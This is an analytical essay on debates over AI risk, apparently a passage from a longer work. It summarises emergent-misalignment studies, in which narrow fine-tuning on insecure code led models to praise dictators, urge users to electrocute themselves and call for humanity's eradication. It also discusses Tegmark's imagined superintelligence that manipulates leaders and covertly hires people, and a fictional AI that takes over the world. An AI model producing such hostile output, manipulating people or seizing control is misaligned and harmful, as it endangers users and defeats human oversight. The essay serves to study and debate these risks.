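In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a language model can start to sound malevolent without anyone training it to. They gave GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the number of examples at 6,000. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

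Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. In GPT-4.1, a later model, the figure was about 50%, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models did not show the effect when Betley and colleagues trained them on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The insecure code was much the same whether or not the user had requested it for teaching, so the model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the intentions behind the code.

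Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity, already present before the harmful training, that corresponds to a reckless speaker rather than a careful one. When he blocked this pattern during training on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the original model, with no harmful training, they rose to as much as 45.4%. But he tested only one fairly small model, and blocking the pattern also stopped that model from learning the narrow bad task. In his runs on Betley's data, the educational code produced slightly more misaligned answers than the plain insecure code, so he did not reproduce the control result.

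Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. Before the harmful training, they measured how similar the model's representation of each test question was to its representation of the training data. After the training, the model tended to give more evil answers to questions that had been closer to the data. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice in the training examples, keeping the content the same, and the effect fell by about half on average.

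The most recent study, by Domingues and colleagues, is from November 2026. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, one at a time, and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately on questions from outside the subject of the training. For each kind they compared the rate before training, *r*₀, with the rate afterwards, *r*₁:

shift = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀).

If a model lied in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of the 80 percentage points between 20% and 100%.

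The average shift ranged from 0.565 for the model Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For anti-human sentiment alone, the same two models scored 0.462 and zero. Both extremes may be misleading, because Ministral also lost some general ability, which can make answers look worse, and the training method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Across the eight models, the insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions, but it made answers more discriminatory. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

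These experiments don't undermine Tegmark's main point that an AI can be dangerous without being malevolent. But he also called the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring", and Eden's report described spontaneous hostility as highly implausible. Both claims look doubtful now that ordinary training on a narrow task has produced models that write calls for human eradication. The experiments mostly measured what models wrote, not whether they would pursue a hostile plan, and the results don't imply that the models felt hatred. By Tegmark's own test, though, a capable system that consistently acted to harm people would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything.

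The contrast between malevolence and competence also leaves out people who would build harmful AI on purpose. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers this the strongest argument against those who dismiss the risk, because engineering that prevents mistakes cannot stop someone who wants to build a dangerous system.

### Tigers and the internet

Yampolskiy includes "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" in his catalogue of sceptical arguments. Tegmark answers that a superintelligent system with an internet connection could make money on financial markets, invent things, manipulate leaders and pay people to do physical work without telling them what it was for.

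His claim that humans control tigers by being smarter needs qualifying, because an unarmed person alone with a tiger is in serious trouble however clever they are. Humans control tigers with guns, fences and vehicles, which many people developed over generations. The machine-learning researcher François Chollet makes a similar objection. AI Myths quotes him at length in *Superintelligence is coming soon*, part of a rival list of myths. Chollet argues that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail at being an octopus, and he says an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. People with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional control over the world, as they would if raw brainpower were enough. Most of our problem-solving ability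 lies in shared tools and institutions, and Chollet expects any rapid gain in intelligence to meet growing friction from its surroundings.

One reply is that differences in IQ between people are a poor guide to much larger differences in intelligence. Eden quotes Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, who attributes humanity's lead over other apes to "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination". Chollet's thought experiment also gives the AI a single human body, while Tegmark imagines a system connected to the internet, where it could use many of the shared tools Chollet considers so important. It might also think much faster. Torres calculates that a simulated human brain, sped up roughly a million times, could do the work of a PhD in under five minutes.

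But earning a PhD in biology takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments and factories would not run a million times faster. Chollet's objection therefore counts more against a takeover within days than against a gradual loss of control over years. An AI's internet connection is also not enough to show that it would cause human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees with Tegmark that existential risk requires neither consciousness nor hostility, but adds that an explanation is still needed of how the damage would become permanent despite safeguards and chances to recover. Tegmark says only that people might lose control if they stopped being the smartest beings on the planet.

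### Can AI talk people into things?

Manipulation is the easiest of these powers to test on current systems. *How do AI models persuade?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes three experiments that the institute ran with several universities and published in *Science*. More than 76,000 people talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

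Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. This increase is relative, so if the simple instruction hypothetically moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the emphasis on facts would move it by 12.7. No other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals, increased persuasiveness as much. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, so the models did not persuade people mainly by targeting their individual weaknesses.

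Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but further training on examples of successful persuasion mattered more, and it made one small open-source model as persuasive as much larger ones. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that control grows with intelligence, since a less capable system with the right training could persuade just as well. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI suggests that models trying to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones, and doesn't conclude that false claims persuade better than true ones.

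These results support Tegmark's claim that a machine can influence people through text alone, but they are much weaker evidence that it could "out-manipulate" human leaders. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers measured their opinions on political issues, not whether they would hand over money, passwords or power. AISI is unsure how many people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations in ordinary life, and says there is little evidence so far of anyone using AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. An AI that paid people to do innocent-looking jobs, as Tegmark also imagines, might not need to change their opinions.

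## How the list was received

People have copied the Future of Life Institute's list more often than they have criticised it. A Blogspot blog reproduced the institute's longer page in February 2018, and IDnext's *Artificial intelligence* also copies it. Torres cited the list in arguing against Shermer. Few people have criticised the web page directly, but people rarely review short explainers, so this doesn't show that everyone agrees with it. Critics have mostly written about Tegmark's book or similar claims by other people, and their objections apply to the list only where it makes the same claim.

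### Reviews of *Life 3.0*

The book spent two weeks on the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list, and Barack Obama included it among his favourites of 2018. Stuart Russell, reviewing it in *Nature*, wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly with the premise", by which he meant that decisions made now may determine whether life spreads through the universe. That claim isn't one of the corrections on the list. Russell was also a sympathetic reader, having written an opinion piece with Tegmark in 2014.

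The science journalist Dan Falk liked the book too. In Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, he wrote that some thinkers would object to treating the brain as a computing machine, and Tegmark's argument from physics depends on that premise.

Rose's *Wall Street Journal* review, *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), called Tegmark's book lucid but said that many computer scientists "fiercely" resist the idea of a superintelligence running amok. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tegmark, who calls it a myth that safety research is hugely controversial, because a computer scientist can think a runaway machine very unlikely and still support some research on preventing one. Rose's main complaint was about the book's dozen or so scenarios for the future. Tegmark neither defends nor refutes most of them, which Rose thought made the exercise seem "divorced from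 reality".

Publishers Weekly saw a tension between Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI and his admission that controlling a superintelligence would be almost impossible. If control is that hard, the insurance argument for safety research is weaker. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, found the case for caution persuasive but had complaints unrelated to the myths, objecting to the flattering treatment of Elon Musk and the many plugs for FLI.

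The economist Robin Hanson criticized the central scenario of *Life 3.0* in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias. ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself.) The book opens with a story about a small team and its AI, Prometheus. Within five hours Prometheus redesigns itself four times and becomes better than people at programming AI. After another five hours it can do half the jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, well enough to earn money. Within three days it can make animated films, and over the following months the team uses it to take over the news media and then the world, with no close rival.

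Hanson thought a 350-page book should argue at length for something so unlike the history of technology, in which progress has mostly been gradual and leading teams have been only modestly ahead, but he found only a few short arguments. Tegmark suspects that a simple design for a better mind exists, but gives little reason to think so. He observes that a team whose AI improved fast enough would stay ahead, but this doesn't show that such fast improvement is likely. Tegmark also points to a long trend towards coordination over larger distances, and Hanson replied that a slow trend hardly implies a sudden takeover by one AI. Hanson added that people mostly learn particular skills and are bad at transferring them, whereas Prometheus first becomes clever in general and can then pick up any skill.

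This is a strong criticism of the book, but it mostly doesn't apply to the list, which counts an intelligence explosion among the open controversies. It does apply to Tegmark's advice to start safety research decades early. Hanson says it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before working on them, and that excessive precaution has arguably killed nuclear power. Waiting is a much worse plan if humanity might not recover from the first serious accident, so the two men disagree about timing partly because they disagree about sudden takeovers. The technical writer Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, described several AI companies competing with one another. That looks more like Hanson's picture than the Prometheus story, but we can't tell from it what would happen once AI systems design their successors unaided.

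Leonardo Impett's review in New Left Review addresses the myths more directly. He calls Tegmark's appeal to a non-negligible possibility a "technofuturist version of Pascal's wager", after the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. The comparison is unfair as a criticism of the home-insurance argument, which requires only an ordinary probability and a modest premium. It fits better when someone sets the possible loss so high that any probability would justify any precaution.

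Impett also disputes the step from computing to intelligence without a body. Alan Turing showed that any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Tegmark infers that computation doesn't depend on what the computer is made of, then says that intelligence needs only an internet connection. Impett accepts Turing's result but denies that the last step follows, because a program that can run on any machine may still be unable to learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. His logic is right, but language models trained largely on text have since learned far more than one would expect from his objection. Tegmark's claim about robots also concerns how an already superintelligent AI could act, and such an AI might have used robots while learning.

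The rest of Impett's review is about things the list leaves out, including the engineering of machine-learning systems and their role in global capitalism.

### Rival lists of myths

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that made the Luddite charge, published its own list of AI myths in June 2016. The five myths are that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy their privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. ITIF compares AI systems to shovels and tractors, and warns that fear could lead policymakers to slow progress. It blames "click-hungry" media for spreading the alarm. Tegmark similarly blames the media for making the debate look more bitter than it is.

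The website AI Myths disputes the claim that "Superintelligence is coming soon". It says that nobody has built general AI or is close to doing so, and that improvements will probably be gradual. It concedes that speculation about superintelligence "cannot be definitively refuted", but makes light of this by adding that nobody can rule out an alien superintelligence on its way to destroy us either. But being unable to rule out two things doesn't make them equally likely, and researchers who give even odds of human-level AI by 2047 aren't in the same position as people who believe such an alien is coming.

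All three lists could be correct if read literally. Nobody knows that AI will exterminate humanity or that superintelligence is coming soon, and Tegmark could accept both statements. The disagreement is over how likely these things are, which the word "myth" obscures. A reader who learns that extinction by AI is a myth will probably conclude that the chance is close to zero, but "AI will exterminate humanity" could be called a myth whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%.

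The two rival lists disagree with each other. ITIF calls it a myth that AI will enable bias and abuse, while AI Myths recommends an article titled "The singularity isn't here yet. Biased AI is." and praises work on the "very real" dangers of today's systems.

The computer scientist Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had used the word "myth" against people worried about AI before FLI published its list. He meant something closer to a religious myth. In his account, talk of a superior machine being leads to broken promises and funding crashes, and it hides the people whose work the machines depend on. His example was automatic translation, which relied on examples from millions of human translators who weren't paid for them. Someone could accept all of Tegmark's corrections and still agree with Lanier on this point, because his argument is about how belief in AI affects people, not what a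 future AI would do.

Writers on Tegmark's side of the debate also treat disputed views as errors. In a 2023 survey of sceptical arguments, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". One of the arguments is that intelligence may be a messy collection of tricks for particular tasks, with no general formula to discover. They begin their reply by admitting that "we cannot say with certainty", even though they class the argument as mistaken. By contrast, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which has a co-author at FLI, treats popular objections as arguments that deserve philosophical analysis.

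Some informed people hold views close to those FLI lists as myths. A review in Communications of the ACM describes the computer scientists Toby Walsh and Melanie Mitchell as sceptics who argue that superintelligence may never be possible, and who worry more about stupid machines that people trust too much. Tegmark's wording allows for their view, because they don't claim to know that superintelligence is impossible. But a hurried reader could think he had refuted them.

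### Are the myths straw men?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made nearly the opposite complaint about Armstrong's 2015 list, arguing that several of its myths were straw men that hardly anyone believed. On Terminator robots, he said that journalists use the pictures to attract readers, and asked why anyone would promote this to a "myth about the AI risk thesis". He also called the myth that AI must be evil to be dangerous a straw man, and thought that the indifferent, goal-driven machine offered in its place was a "trivially stupid" design that would never work. He accepted Armstrong's correction about timing, but considered it only partly true that people worried about AI don't want to stop AI research. Another reader of Armstrong's list replied that they did want to stop all of it.

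Tegmark's list has versions of the items on robots, evil and timing, so Loosemore's complaints could also apply to it, though he never made them about FLI's text. There is good evidence, however, that people do hold some of these beliefs. Muehlhauser keeps a list of replies to critics, with a note on what each critic seems to have got wrong. He puts "malevolence confusion" beside Rodney Brooks, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher John Searle. For another computer scientist, Pedro Domingos, he writes "Consciousness confusion? Not sure." These are an opponent's labels and the critics might reject them, but Muehlhauser was arguing with real people.

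Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide better evidence in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. In a "considerable proportion" of the papers, the definition of AI that escapes control involves mental states such as consciousness, sentience or moral feeling, and they cite nine examples. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides history at the moment when AI becomes self-conscious. So the belief that Tegmark attributes to tabloids also appears in scholarly papers about the risk he wants people to take seriously. Bareis and colleagues think much of this literature is too speculative to guide policy, and they would be unlikely to take the finding as support for FLI.

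The best defence of a list like Tegmark's is that several of its items describe what worried people think. If a newspaper reports that Hawking fears evil robots when he fears competent machines with the wrong goals, Tegmark can correct it without proving that the risk is real. He needs to prove more when he says that machines can control humans or that consciousness is irrelevant, because those are claims about AI and informed people dispute them. Dismissing Terminator pictures also does not answer stronger arguments, such as Hanson's doubts about sudden takeovers.

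### What AI experts believe

Surveys can show whether such beliefs are common among experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about one in ten were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. The response rate was only about 10%, so people with strong views may well be overrepresented.

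Field asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for MIRI's point about steps that are useful for almost any goal. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) But 43% were similarly unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine learning, so experts don't know every term in their own field. Respondents could also hold the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

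Some beliefs close to Tegmark's myths had considerable support among respondents. Of those surveyed, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Responses were closer to Tegmark's view on the controversy myths, as 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so most respondents agreed that the risks deserve attention, but they disagreed about how large they are.

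Field also asked experts for the "top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI" and published a selection of the answers, in which they named each other's opinions. One person named the belief that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly", another the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and a third the belief that catastrophe is impossible. One answer could have come from FLI's list, since it described AGI developing consciousness and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies".

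Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term, so 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

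### Does explanation change minds?

Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four readings at random. One was an excerpt from Russell's essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", which the Future of Life Institute recommends at the end of its list. The others were Bill Joy's 2000 warning about technology, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best, but none of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

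The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had run a much larger experiment in 2016 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. *AI Persuasion Experiment* invited anyone to take part, and *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reported the outcome. About three thousand people read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. FLI's text was not among the five. Four of the essays were about AI risk: one from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own list of questions and answers, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, asked whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo.

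Alexander's main question was how concerned people were about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reading an essay raised the average by about half a point. All four essays raised concern more than the placebo did, but the differences among the four weren't statistically significant. A month later about two thirds of the effect remained, although roughly a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey. People who knew only a little about the subject moved 0.8 points, which Alexander didn't consider much different from the overall figure.

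Alexander's participants were a poor sample of the public. They read a blog that often discussed AI, only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and many admired him. One commenter suggested that some were just being polite. Alexander had asked only half of them for their opinions beforehand, so that the others wouldn't feel they had to raise an earlier score. Both halves gave similar results, but that doesn't rule out politeness, because people in either half could have agreed with an essay to please its host.

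The experiment also measured concern, which can rise without readers becoming better informed. Participants rated how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity", and the average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8. A reader who had just learned from Tegmark that the danger is competence, not malice, might reasonably have given a lower number.
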